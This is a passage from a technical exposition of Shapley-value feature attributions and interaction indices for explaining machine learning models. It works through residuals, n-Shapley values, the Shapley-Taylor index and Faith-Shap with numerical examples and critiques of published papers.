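Groups of features also have residuals. Kumar and colleagues compare x1 + x2 + x3 with x1 + 2x2x3, using independent features with mean zero. At (1, 1, 1), every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both models. In the second model, x2 and x3 have nonzero residuals, but the residual of the pair {x2, x3} is zero, so the two features interact only with each other. These residuals describe a single prediction. If x2 were 0, the product would be zero and so would all the residuals, even though the model still contains an interaction.

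### What the residuals detected

Kumar and colleagues' main experiment used 20,560 records of whether an office room was occupied. They trained a small decision tree on two features, light level and hour, and calculated exact Shapley values and residuals for 1,000 test cases. For a group of cases with light levels near 320, the Shapley value of light was close to zero but its residual was large.

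They work through one such case, at hour 10. The average predicted probability of occupancy is 0.24. Knowing only the light level raises it to 0.40, and knowing only the hour raises it to 0.25. With both known, the prediction is 0.01. Light therefore raises the prediction by 0.16 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.24 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is −0.04. The interaction is −0.40, which gives a residual norm of 0.20, five times the magnitude of the Shapley value. This shows cancellation occurs in a model trained on real data, but a two-feature example is little evidence of how often it occurs in larger models.

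The meaning of a residual depends on the value function. Interventional residuals come only from interactions in the model, while observational ones can also come from correlation between features. For the model x1 + 3x2, with normal features and a correlation of α, Kumar and colleagues find Shapley values of 1 + α and 3 − α at (1, 1), and a residual of 2α for both features. When α is close to 1, the attributions are nearly equal, although changing x2 still has three times the effect of changing x1 by the same amount. The large residual is a warning against reading the attributions as the effects of such changes.

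Correlation can also hide an interaction from an observational residual. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) derives a formula for models of the form x1 + x2 + ax1x2 with normal features. If a = 2 and the correlation is 0.5, the residual at (1, 1) is zero. Each feature adds 1.5 whether it comes first or second, because the effects of the product and the correlation cancel.

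The size of a residual also depends partly on convention. Stern and Tettenhorst show that weighting some steps more than others in the fit still gives the same Shapley values, as long as the weights treat all features alike. However, the fitted games and the residuals change. The weights don't affect whether a residual is zero, so that result is more robust than a comparison of norms.

Computation is a more immediate obstacle. The exact method requires computing v for every set of features, which Kumar and colleagues consider practical for at most 20 to 30 features. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) says exact residuals require too much computation for language models and instead uses an approximation based on the Shapley-Taylor index. Kumar and colleagues also warn that users may misinterpret residuals, and they did not test whether seeing residuals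 helps people make better decisions.

### When the total is enough

Any summary of 15 numbers in 4 must lose something, so the loss is a good objection to Shapley values only if the missing information would change the answer to the question someone is asking.

Shapley values are enough for questions about total credit. Béal and colleagues explain that every game is the sum of an additive game with the same Shapley values and a game in which everyone's Shapley value is zero. If we accept Shapley's axioms, the second game doesn't affect how we divide the 13 among four features. Similarly, the company whose profit depends on who comes to work needs only one number per employee to share out a bonus, but to decide who could take the same day off, it also needs to know who depends on whom.

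Most people who ask for an explanation of a model are probably asking the latter kind of question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two justifications for these methods, their mathematical properties and their suitability for explanation. The argument about total credit supports the first but does not establish the second.

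*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) identifies three tasks for which attributions may be inadequate: predicting how the model's output would change with its input, advising someone how to get a different decision, and finding features the model relies on spuriously. The theorems cover methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline and which treat the features of an additive model separately. For moderately rich classes of models, and without strong assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm, we cannot conclude that a user of such a method does better than random guessing at these tasks.

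This is a limit on what attributions can guarantee, not an estimate of how often they mislead people in practice. Interactions aren't the only reason for it. Even in an additive model, income's attribution at one income level doesn't show the shape of its effect at other levels.

Lending shows the practical cost of leaving out interactions. Suppose an applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation, and we compare them with a reference applicant who has neither. In each of three models, the two factors together raise the log-odds of default by 4:

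| Model | Either factor alone | Both factors | Shapley values | Reduction from correcting one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor adds 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| Both factors are necessary | 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Either factor is enough | 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

A notice based on the Shapley values would list both factors as equally important under all three models. But paying down the debt would remove half of the increase under the first model, all of it under the second and none of it under the third.

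The residual norms are 0, 2 and 2. They show which two models have interactions but not how those two differ, even though the applicant should get opposite advice from them. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot show whether features reinforce each other or are redundant. The sign of the interaction does show this, since the interaction is +4 when both factors are necessary and −4 when either is enough.

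## The Shapley interaction index and n-Shapley values

We can tell whether two features reinforce each other by comparing their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. In the lending example, the difference was 4 when both risk factors were necessary and −4 when either was enough. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) compares positive interaction to taking the minimum of several criteria and negative interaction to taking the maximum.

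### The discrete derivative

With more than two features, the difference can depend on which other features we already know. We call this set of known features the context, T. The discrete derivative of the pair {i, j} in the context T is

Δ_ij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

It measures how much more feature i adds to T when j is present than when j is absent. For features 1 and 2 in the four-feature example at (1, 1, 1, 1), there are four possible contexts:

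| Context T | v(T ∪ {1, 2}) | v(T ∪ {1}) | v(T ∪ {2}) | v(T) | Discrete derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| {3} | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| {4} | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| {3, 4} | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

For three features, the discrete derivative is the change in a pair's derivative when the third feature joins the context. Continuing in this way gives the formula for any set S and any context T outside S:

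Δ_S(T) = sum, over all subsets L of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(T ∪ L)

In the empty context, the derivative of S is the dividend of S. In a larger context T, it is the sum of the dividends of S and of every set made by adding features from T to S. For the pair {1, 2}, a dividend that involves x1 but not x2 appears in v(T ∪ {1, 2}) and v(T ∪ {1}) with opposite signs, so it cancels. A dividend that involves neither feature appears in all four terms and also cancels. The derivative in the context {3, 4} is therefore 4 + 6 = 10, the sum of the dividends of {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3, 4}.

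### Averaging over contexts

The Shapley interaction index of S, written I(S), is a weighted average of these derivatives:

I(S) = sum, over all sets T outside S, of [ |T|! (d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S(T)

To get the weights, we treat S as a single player and let it and the other d − |S| features arrive in random order. The weight of T is the probability that exactly the features in T arrive before S. In the four-feature example, the pair {1, 2} and the two other features make three players, so the weights are the three-feature Shapley weights, which are 1/3 for the empty context, 1/6 each for {3} and {4}, and 1/3 for {3, 4}. The index of {1, 2} is 4/3 + 4/6 + 4/6 + 10/3 = 6. If S is a single feature, the index is its Shapley value.

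The index also has a simple form in dividends:

I(S) = sum, over all sets U containing S, of m(U) / (|U| − |S| + 1)

The dividend of U counts only when the player S arrives after all the features of U outside S. This happens in 1/(|U| − |S| + 1) of the orders, because S must come last among |U| − |S| + 1 players. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, get the same average by including each of the other features with probability p and then averaging over all p between 0 and 1.

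In the example, the index is 4 + 6/3 = 6 for {1, 2} and 6/3 = 2 for each of the other five pairs. The pair {3, 4} has an index of 2 even though no component of the model involves just those two features. This is because the index averages a pair's interaction over contexts, so it includes part of every larger interaction that contains the pair.

Averaging also hides how much the interaction depends on the context. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, propose a separate average for each context size. For {1, 2}, these averages are 4 with no other feature present, 4 with one and 10 with two. Their mean is the index of 6, but the jump to 10 shows that x3 and x4 together affect how x1 and x2 interact.

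### The recursive axiom

In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) derived the index from axioms. They started with versions of linearity, dummy and symmetry for sets of players. Linearity and dummy make the index a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, and symmetry makes the weights depend only on the sizes of S and T. Many weights still satisfy these conditions, so Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom, which requires that for any feature j in S, the interaction of S equals the interaction of the other features in S when j is always present, minus their interaction when j is always absent.

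For S = {1, 2}, this means comparing two Shapley values of x1. If x2 is always present, x1 has a dividend of 2 + 4 = 6 by itself and shares a dividend of 6 with x3 and x4, so its Shapley value is 6 + 6/3 = 8. If x2 is always absent, x1 has only its main effect of 2. The difference is 6, as before.

We can get the same answer by merging x1 and x2 into one player. This player has a dividend of 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 by itself and shares the dividend of 6 with x3 and x4, so its Shapley value is 7 + 6/3 = 9. Subtracting the Shapley values of x1 without x2 and x2 without x1 leaves 9 − 2 − 1 = 6. Grabisch and Roubens extend this calculation to larger sets and prove that it is equivalent to the other form of the axiom, given linearity, dummy and symmetry.

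Applying the axiom repeatedly reduces every interaction to values of single players. Once we choose the Shapley value for single players, only one index satisfies the axioms. If we instead choose the Banzhaf value, which gives every context the same weight, we get the Banzhaf interaction index. For {1, 2}, that index is the plain average of 4, 4, 4 and 10, or 5.5.

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) argues that the recursive axiom is less natural than the others because it mainly serves to make the index unique. Gevaert and Saeys report similar criticism and note that other researchers have derived the same index from axioms that don't include the recursive one. The criticism seems a little harsh, since comparing what happens with and without a feature is a sensible way to define interaction. The more serious problem is that the index violates efficiency.

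In the four-feature example, the single features add up to 13 and the pairs to 6 + 5 × 2 = 16, so the total is 29, more than twice the prediction. Tsai and colleagues explain that adding interactions to the Shapley values preserves efficiency only if the interactions sum to zero.

### SHAP interaction values

One solution for pairs is to subtract the interactions from the Shapley values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* does this with SHAP interaction values, which give each feature in a pair half of the pair's index. The paper defines a feature's main effect as its Shapley value minus its halves of all the pairs it belongs to. We can arrange the results in a matrix, with main effects on the diagonal:

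| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| x2 | 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Each row adds up to one feature's Shapley value, so the whole matrix adds up to 13. Adding the two halves of each pair's interaction gives an explanation of order 2. Its values are 6 for {1, 2}, 2 for each of the other pairs, and 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −1.5 for the single features.

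These main effects differ from the model's. Features 3 and 4 have no main effects in the model, but each gets −1.5. Feature 2 has a main effect of 1 but gets −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

The errors come from the four-way interaction. Each of the six pairs gets 2 from it, for a total of 12, so the single features must get a total of −6 for the sum to be 6. Feature 3, for example, starts with its Shapley share of 1.5 and loses 1 for each of its three pairs.

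The value of −1.5 depends on features other than x3. If x4 changes to −1 and everything else stays the same, the four-way interaction becomes −6 and the reported main effect of x3 becomes 1.5. It would be safer to call the diagonal entries remainders. An explanation limited to single features and pairs has to include the four-way interaction in those terms, so some distortion is unavoidable, but the main effects don't have to change. The order-2 Shapley-Taylor index, for example, leaves them unchanged.

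### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg extended SHAP interaction values to any maximum order n. Their n-Shapley values start with the ordinary Shapley values at n = 1 and add one order at a time. At each step, the new sets of size n get their Shapley interaction index, and every smaller set gets a correction:

- if |S| = n, Φ^n(S) = I(S)
- if |S| < n, Φ^n(S) = Φ^(n−1)(S) + B_(n−|S|) × the sum of I(U) over all sets U of size n that contain S

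The correcting weights B_k are the Bernoulli numbers, which begin B_0 = 1, B_1 = −1/2, B_2 = 1/6, B_3 = 0 and B_4 = −1/30. When we add a set U of size n, the total rises by I(U), and efficiency requires the corrections to the smaller sets inside U to cancel this increase. This requirement determines the weights. A pair contains two single features, so 1 + 2B_1 = 0 and B_1 = −1/2. A set of three contains three pairs and three single features, so 1 + 3B_1 + 3B_2 = 0 and B_2 = 1/6. The same calculation for four features gives 1 + 4B_1 + 6B_2 + 4B_3 = 0, so B_3 = 0.

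For the four-feature example, the attributions at each order are:

| Order n | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4, each | {1, 2} | Each other pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 6 | 2 | – | – |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every row adds up to 13 when we count all the pairs and triples. At order 3, the main effects are correct, but each of the four triples gets a value of 3 although the model has no three-way interactions. Only order 4 includes a term for the four-way interaction, and at that order all the attributions equal the model's components.

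### How larger interactions affect smaller sets

We can calculate exactly how much of each component ends up in the attribution of a smaller set. Applying the recursion repeatedly gives

Φ^n(S) = sum, over all sets J outside S with at most n − |S| features, of B_|J| × I(S ∪ J)

Consider a component f_U, where U has m more features than S. It contributes to I(S ∪ J) only if J consists of some of those m features. If J has k of them, the dividend formula gives f_U the weight 1/(m − k + 1), and there are (m choose k) ways to choose J. With r = n − |S|, the coefficient of f_U in Φ^n(S) is therefore

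C(r, m) = sum, for k from 0 to r, of (m choose k) × B_k / (m − k + 1)

The terms with k greater than m are zero. If U has at most n features, then m is at most r and, by the definition of the Bernoulli numbers, the coefficient is 1 when U = S and zero otherwise. The n-Shapley value of S is therefore f_S plus weighted components of order above n, as the recovery theorem requires.

For a single feature at order 2, r = 1. The four-way interaction has m = 3, so its coefficient is 1/4 + 3 × (−1/2)/3 = −1/4, and feature 3 gets −6/4 = −1.5. Bordt and von Luxburg's paper has (r choose k) instead of (m choose k), apparently a misprint. With that version, the coefficient would be 1/12, feature 3 would get 0.5, and all the attributions of order 2 would add up to 21 instead of 13.

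The distortion at order 2 can be much larger than in our example. For an interaction among u features, each single feature gets 1/u − 1/2 of the interaction and each pair gets 1/(u − 1). If ten features have an interaction worth 6, the 45 pairs get about 0.67 each, or 30 in total, and the ten single features get −2.4 each, or −24 in total. The totals add up to 6, as they should, but each is several times larger in magnitude than the interaction.

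### From Shapley values to the full decomposition

When n = d, no higher-order components remain, so the n-Shapley values are the dividends. Grabisch and colleagues had already found the formula for this case, which expresses every dividend as a sum of Shapley interaction indices weighted by Bernoulli numbers. When n < d, n-Shapley values truncate this sum, which is why they can include main effects that the model does not have.

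Bordt and von Luxburg show that dividing each n-Shapley value equally among the features involved, then adding up each feature's shares, gives the ordinary Shapley values for any order n. At order 3, for example, feature 3 gets 0 − 3/2 + 9/3 = 1.5. They use this to draw a bar for each feature, with one segment for its share of each order of interaction. The bars show how much of a Shapley value comes from interactions, but usually not which features interact. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024), which calls these values n-SII, describes them as a local GAM and recommends studies to test whether higher-order explanations help users understand a model.

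Bordt and von Luxburg illustrate the effect of raising n using a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts from ten characteristics whether a person earns more than $50,000. The classifier bases each prediction on the most similar people in the data. When n = 1, people of the same age have different attributions for age, so the points in a plot of attribution against age scatter around a general trend. When n = 10, the points lie on a single curve, which is the main effect of age.

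They say that the attributions represent the components increasingly precisely as n grows. This was true for age, but the coefficients do not guarantee a steady improvement. If a model consists only of a ten-feature interaction worth 1 at the point we are explaining, every main effect is zero, but the attribution of each single feature changes with the order as follows:

| Order n | 1 | 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 and 6 | 7 and 8 | 9 and 10 |
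|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |

The ordinary Shapley value is closer to the true main effect than any attribution from order 2 to order 8.

Bordt and von Luxburg also suggest comparing different orders to see how much interaction a model contains. If the attributions change when we raise n, the model must have interactions above the lower order. If they stay the same for one prediction, the model may still have such interactions. Suppose we change the four-feature example by adding an interaction worth −3 for every set of three features. Each triple then has an index of −3 + 6/2 = 0, so orders 2 and 3 give identical explanations, although the model has four three-way interactions and a four-way one.

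## The Shapley-Taylor index

If a model has interactions above the maximum order of an explanation, their value has to be assigned to smaller sets. n-Shapley values spread it over all of these sets, which is why feature 2 in the four-feature example had a reported main effect of −0.5 instead of 1 at order 2. Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed an index that assigns this value only to sets of the maximum order, so sets below that order keep their exact dividends.

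### Definition by random order

Let n be the maximum order. For a set S with fewer than n features, the index is the discrete derivative of S in the empty context, which is the dividend m(S). For a set S with exactly n features, we order all d features, take the discrete derivative of S in the context of the features that come before every member of S, and average the result over all possible orders. When n = 1, the context of a feature is the set of features before it, so the index is the ordinary Shapley value.

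In the order 3, 1, 4, 2, for example, the context of the pair {1, 2} is {3}, because x1 comes straight after x3. The Shapley interaction index instead merges the pair into one player, which tends to arrive later than the first of two separate players. It therefore gives large contexts more weight:

| Context | Discrete derivative of {1, 2} | Weight, Shapley-Taylor | Weight, Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
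| ∅ | 4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| {3} | 4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {4} | 4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {3, 4} | 10 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Weighted average | | 5 | 6 |

To find the Shapley-Taylor weights in general, we need the probability that exactly the features in T come before S. The features in T must fill the first |T| places, which has probability 1/(d choose |T|), and the next feature must belong to S, which has probability n/(d − |T|). Multiplying the two gives the closed formula for a set S of n features:

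index of S = (n/d) × sum, over all sets T outside S, of Δ_S(T) / (d − 1 choose |T|)

### What happens to larger interactions

In the four-feature example at (1, 1, 1, 1), every pair other than {1, 2} has a discrete derivative of 6 when the other two features are present and 0 otherwise, so its index is 6/6 = 1. The attributions at each order are:

| Order n | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4, each | {1, 2} | Each other pair | Each triple | All four |
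|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each row adds up to 13 when we count all the pairs and triples. The main effects are correct from order 2 onwards and the pairs from order 3 onwards. Raising n doesn't change attributions below the maximum order, whereas n-Shapley values can move away from the true main effects before reaching them.

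The top row of sets in any explanation absorbs the rest. For a set S of n features,

index of S = sum, over all sets U containing S, of m(U) / (|U| choose n)

This is because, in any one order, an interaction among the features in U is credited only to the last n of them to arrive. Each group of n features in U is last equally often, so every group gets the same share. The four-way interaction has a value of 6 and contains six pairs, so each pair gets 1 at order 2. At order 3, each of the four triples gets 1.5.

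If the model has no interactions above order n, the maximum-order terms are exact too, by the recovery theorem of Bordt and von Luxburg.

Otherwise, we cannot tell from the explanation how much of a maximum-order term is an interaction of that order. The order-2 row above would be the same for this model, which has only pairwise interactions:

2x1 + x2 + 5x1x2 + x1x3 + x1x4 + x2x3 + x2x4 + x3x4

Changing x3 to −1 lowers this model's prediction from 13 to 7, but lowers the four-feature model's to 1. The pair {3, 4} has an attribution of 1 in both models, although only this model has a component for that pair.

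What counts as exact also depends on the value function. As Gevaert and Saeys note, the index works with either the interventional or the observational value function, and the choice affects how it treats features the model ignores. With the interventional value function, the order-2 attributions of single features follow their partial dependence curves, shifted by a constant.

### The interaction distribution axiom

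The linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms all have versions for sets of features. The dummy axiom, for example, requires that a feature which adds the same amount to every set gets that amount by itself and has no interactions. For n above 1, these four axioms no longer determine a single index, so Sundararajan and colleagues add a fifth.

The interaction distribution axiom concerns games whose value is nonzero only when all the features in some set T are present. In such a game, a set smaller than T has an index of zero unless its size equals the explanation's maximum order. An interaction of four features therefore cannot add to a main effect in an explanation of order 2.

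The uniqueness proof resembles the proof of equal division. By linearity, it is enough to find the attributions in a game that pays 1 when all of T is present:

- A set with any feature outside T gets zero, by the dummy axiom.
- If T has fewer than n features, its smaller subsets get zero by interaction distribution. Only T itself is left, so by efficiency it gets the whole 1.
- If T has n features or more, its subsets with fewer than n features again get zero. Its subsets with exactly n features get equal amounts by symmetry, and by efficiency these add up to 1, so each gets 1/(|T| choose n).

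These are the shares in the dividend formula, so no other index satisfies all five axioms.

An order-2 explanation of a four-feature interaction worth 1 shows why the fifth axiom is necessary. Symmetry gives every single feature the same share a and every pair the same share b, and efficiency requires 4a + 6b = 1. The Shapley-Taylor index sets a = 0 and b = 1/6, but many other choices also satisfy this equation.

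Sundararajan and colleagues mention one alternative, which applies Shapley's rule twice. It treats a feature's Shapley value as a value function and divides it among all the features. In the four-feature interaction, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4, which splits into four parts of 1/16, one for the feature alone and one for each of its three pairs. Each pair receives a part from both of its members, so a = 1/16 and b = 1/8. Sundararajan and colleagues leave open which axiom would single out this rule.

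The rival index satisfies the first four axioms but does not recover even a model of order 2. For f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 at (1, 1), it moves 1 from the interaction to each feature, giving 3 for x1, 2 for x2 and 2 for their interaction instead of 2, 1 and 4. This seems the best argument for the fifth axiom, at least for interactions small enough for the explanation to report. The argument is weaker for larger interactions, and Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley-Taylor index favours the maximum order too much. The uniqueness result is also less persuasive than Shapley's, because the fifth axiom directly specifies where interactions may not be assigned.

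### The Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion describes a function by its derivatives at one point. If we stop after a few terms, a remainder makes up the difference. To get something we can differentiate from a game, suppose that feature i is present with probability p_i, independently of the others. The expected value of v is called the multilinear extension of the game. Each dividend counts only when all the features in its set are present, so for the four-feature example it is

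h(p1, p2, p3, p4) = 2p1 + p2 + 4p1p2 + 6p1p2p3p4

If we set all four probabilities to t, we get g(t) = 3t + 4t² + 6t⁴, which rises from v(∅) = 0 at t = 0 to the prediction of 13 at t = 1. Expanding g around 0 and stopping after the first derivative gives

g(1) = g(0) + g′(0) + integral from 0 to 1 of (1 − t) g″(t) dt = 0 + 3 + 10

The 3 is the sum of the main effects, and the derivatives of h at zero give them separately as 2, 1, 0 and 0. The remainder of 10 contains the pairwise interaction and the four-way one. To divide it among pairs, we use the second derivative of h with respect to both features in a pair. For {1, 2} this is 4 + 6t² when all the probabilities equal t, and the pair's part of the remainder is

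integral from 0 to 1 of 2(1 − t)(4 + 6t²) dt = 4 + 1 = 5

For every other pair, the derivative is 6t² and the integral is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove the general case. The terms below order n in the expansion give the indices of sets with fewer than n features, and the remainder gives the indices of sets of size n, with the weight n(1 − t)^(n−1) in place of 2(1 − t).

If each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, the weight 2(1 − t) is the probability density of the earlier of a pair's two arrivals, which is when the pair's context is fixed. The Shapley interaction index instead merges the pair into one feature, whose single arrival time is uniformly distributed. It therefore averages 4 + 6t² with equal weight, which gives 4 + 2 = 6.

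*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) repeats the comparison with a Taylor series and its remainder. This comparison can mislead. We usually stop a Taylor series early because the remainder is small near the point of expansion. Here we expand around a game with no features present and evaluate it with all of them present, so the remainder can be most of the prediction, as it is in this example. The derivatives also describe the effect of making a feature present rather than slightly changing its value.

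Sundararajan and colleagues asked whether ordinary derivatives of the model could give a similar index for continuous features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a method called Integrated Hessians as the continuous analogue, but this method is closer to the rival rule above, which applies Shapley's rule twice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, explain that Integrated Hessians applies the integrated gradients method twice. That method adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. For the product 4x1x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), their formula for Integrated Hessians gives 1 to each feature and 2 to the pair, the same division as the rival rule.

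### Objections to the Shapley interaction index

Sundararajan and colleagues make their case against the older index with two small games. The first has three features that are either present (1) or absent (0):

x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1x2x3

When all three features are present, the order-2 Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, so the pairs together get 1.5 times the value of the interaction, an excess like the one in the four-feature example. For a product of d features, the pairs together get d/2 times the product's value, so no single factor corrects the excess for every d.

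Under the paper's own definition of SHAP interaction values, each main effect is 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6, which is negative only when c exceeds 6. The paper prints 1 − c/3 instead and concludes that the main effects turn negative when c exceeds 3. Its objection still holds with the corrected threshold.

The second game is a majority vote, whose value is 1 if at least half of the features are present and 0 otherwise. With three features, the order-2 Shapley-Taylor index gives zero to each feature and 1/3 to each pair. The Shapley interaction index gives zero to every pair, even though a single feature has a value of zero on its own. A pair's discrete derivative is 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present, and the Shapley interaction index weights these two cases equally, so they cancel. The Shapley-Taylor index weights them 2/3 and 1/3, which gives each pair 1/3.

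Zero is a poor answer to whether two voters interact. But the Shapley-Taylor value of 1/3 doesn't show that the sign of their interaction depends on the third voter. The value is positive only because the index gives more weight to small contexts.

Sundararajan and colleagues also find it unintuitive that the Shapley interaction index of all three features is −2. This is a less convincing reason to prefer their own index, because −2 is the dividend of the full set, and the Shapley-Taylor index of order 3 also gives −2 to the triple. It gives 1 to each pair, so the values add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues further show that the sum of the Shapley interaction indices over all sets grows rapidly with the number of voters and alternates in sign, while the value of the full set stays at 1. This happens because the Shapley interaction index is not efficient. A user who looked only at pairs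 would never add up these values, but would still see the zeros for the pairs.

### Experiments on text and house prices

The paper first appeared in 2019 and applies the index to three models from that period, mainly as illustrations.

One was a convolutional neural network that scores the sentiment of film reviews. They represented an absent word by a vector of zeros and looked for word pairs with large interactions in 100 test sentences. In a sentence promising that fans of detective stories "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the score. The word "both" strengthened "inspiring", with an interaction of 0.1. Less expectedly, "A" and "crisp" at the start of a review had an interaction of 0.48, even though "A" had almost no main effect. In a sentence about other people making a "terrific" effort, the interaction was −0.545,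 which the authors interpret as the network discounting sentiment in the third person. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often such patterns occur.

The second model was a random forest trained on 385 cases from the Boston house-price data, with another 121 for testing. An absent feature took its average value in the training data. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. When the predicted price was below average, for instance, the main effects were negative but the pairwise interactions were positive, so two unfavorable features together lowered the prediction by less than the sum of their separate effects. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that correlation between the features explains this. They did not test it, and independent features would produce the same pattern if the forest's predictions leveled off after the first unfavorable feature.

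The third was QANet, a network that answers questions by selecting a passage from a paragraph. Earlier work had examined whether such models ignored important words in the question, but not which words in the paragraph the models matched to those words. The index showed an interaction between "percentage" in a question and "percent" in the paragraph, and another between the two occurrences of "total touchdowns".

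For both language tasks, calculating the index for all the words would have taken too long, so the experiments used integrated gradients to select a few influential words and then applied the exact formula to those. This selection could miss a word whose main effect and interactions cancel, where an interaction index would be especially useful.

### Main effects in a medical model

Nohara, Inoguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Colon Cancer Using SHAP*, used the order-2 index to split a Shapley value into its parts. As with SHAP interaction values, a feature's main effect plus half of its index with each other feature equals its Shapley value. For x1 in the four-feature example, this is 2 + (5 + 1 + 1)/2 = 5.5.

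A study of 29,080 patients at Kyushu University Hospital, 315 of whom developed colon cancer, used boosted trees to model the risk from seven characteristics. At a bilirubin level of 1.2 mg/dl, the Shapley values of bilirubin ranged from about −0.4 to −0.2. Without the interactions, nearly all the values were close to −0.3. The main effect of bilirubin fell sharply above that level, but for patients in their twenties a rise in its interaction with age cancelled the fall. The main effect of age had a standard deviation of 0.763, compared with 0.115 for the main effect of bilirubin and 0.044 for the interaction between them.

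Shapley interaction values and the Shapley-Taylor index agree on a model with only pairwise interactions, and differ only when larger interactions are present. Nohara and colleagues say, incorrectly, that Shapley interaction values cannot separate main effects from interactions in a model with only pairwise interactions. They also conclude that high bilirubin helps to prevent colon cancer, especially in older people, but the index cannot establish this because it describes a model fitted to hospital records. The model was only moderately accurate, with an average AUC of 0.661, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that it ranks every patient who develops cancer above all those who don't.

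## Faith-Shap and the comparison of the indices

The Shapley-Taylor index and n-Shapley values are both built from discrete derivatives. Tsai and colleagues instead start from an approximation problem. They assign numbers only to small sets of features and choose the numbers that best reproduce v(S) for every set S. The Shapley values solve this problem for single features, and their index, Faith-Shap, solves it with interactions included.

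### Shapley values as a best fit

Shapley values add up to v(all features) − v(∅), but they rarely add up to v(S) for smaller sets S. For f = 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 at (1, 1), v({1}) is 2, v({2}) is 1 and v({1, 2}) is 7, while the Shapley values are 4 and 3. Least squares gives the same values if we look for the two numbers closest to 2 and 1 that add up to exactly 7. Their sum must exceed 2 + 1 by 4, and the sum of the squared errors is smallest when each number exceeds its target by 2, so least squares also splits the interaction equally.

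With d features, the Shapley values minimize

sum, over all sets S except ∅ and the full set, of μ(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of φ_i over i in S) ]²

among all numbers φ_i that add up to v(all features) − v(∅). The weights are

μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

With four features, the fit behind KernelSHAP gives each set of one or three features a weight of 1/4 and each pair a weight of 1/8. Tsai and colleagues credit this result to Charnes, Golany and colleagues, who published it in 1988.

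### Adding interactions to the fit

For a maximum order n, Faith-Shap approximates v(S) by the sum of the attributions of all subsets of S with at most n features. It keeps the same weights and still requires an exact fit at the empty set and the full set. The attribution of the empty set is therefore v(∅), and the others add up to v(all features) − v(∅).

In the four-feature example at (1, 1, 1, 1), an explanation of order 2 can reproduce 2x1, x2 and 4x1x2 exactly. Because the fit is linear in v, we can approximate the remaining term separately. That term contributes 6 when all four features are present and nothing otherwise. It treats the features alike, so every single feature gets the same number a and every pair the same number b:

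| Features present | Number of sets | Weight of each set | True value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 0 | a |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 0 | 2a + b |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 3a + 3b |
| 4 | 1 | exact | 6 | 4a + 6b |

We minimize a² + (3/4)(2a + b)² + (3a + 3b)² subject to 4a + 6b = 6. The solution is a = −1.2 and b = 1.8. The pair terms have to be positive for the fit to reach 6 at the full set, and the negative single-feature terms keep the fitted values low for smaller sets, where the true value is zero.

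Adding the components of order 1 and 2 gives 0.8, −0.2, −1.2 and −1.2 for the single features, 5.8 for {1, 2} and 1.8 for each of the other pairs. These values sum to 13.

Tsai and colleagues solved the problem in general. In dividends, the attribution of a nonempty set S with at most n features is

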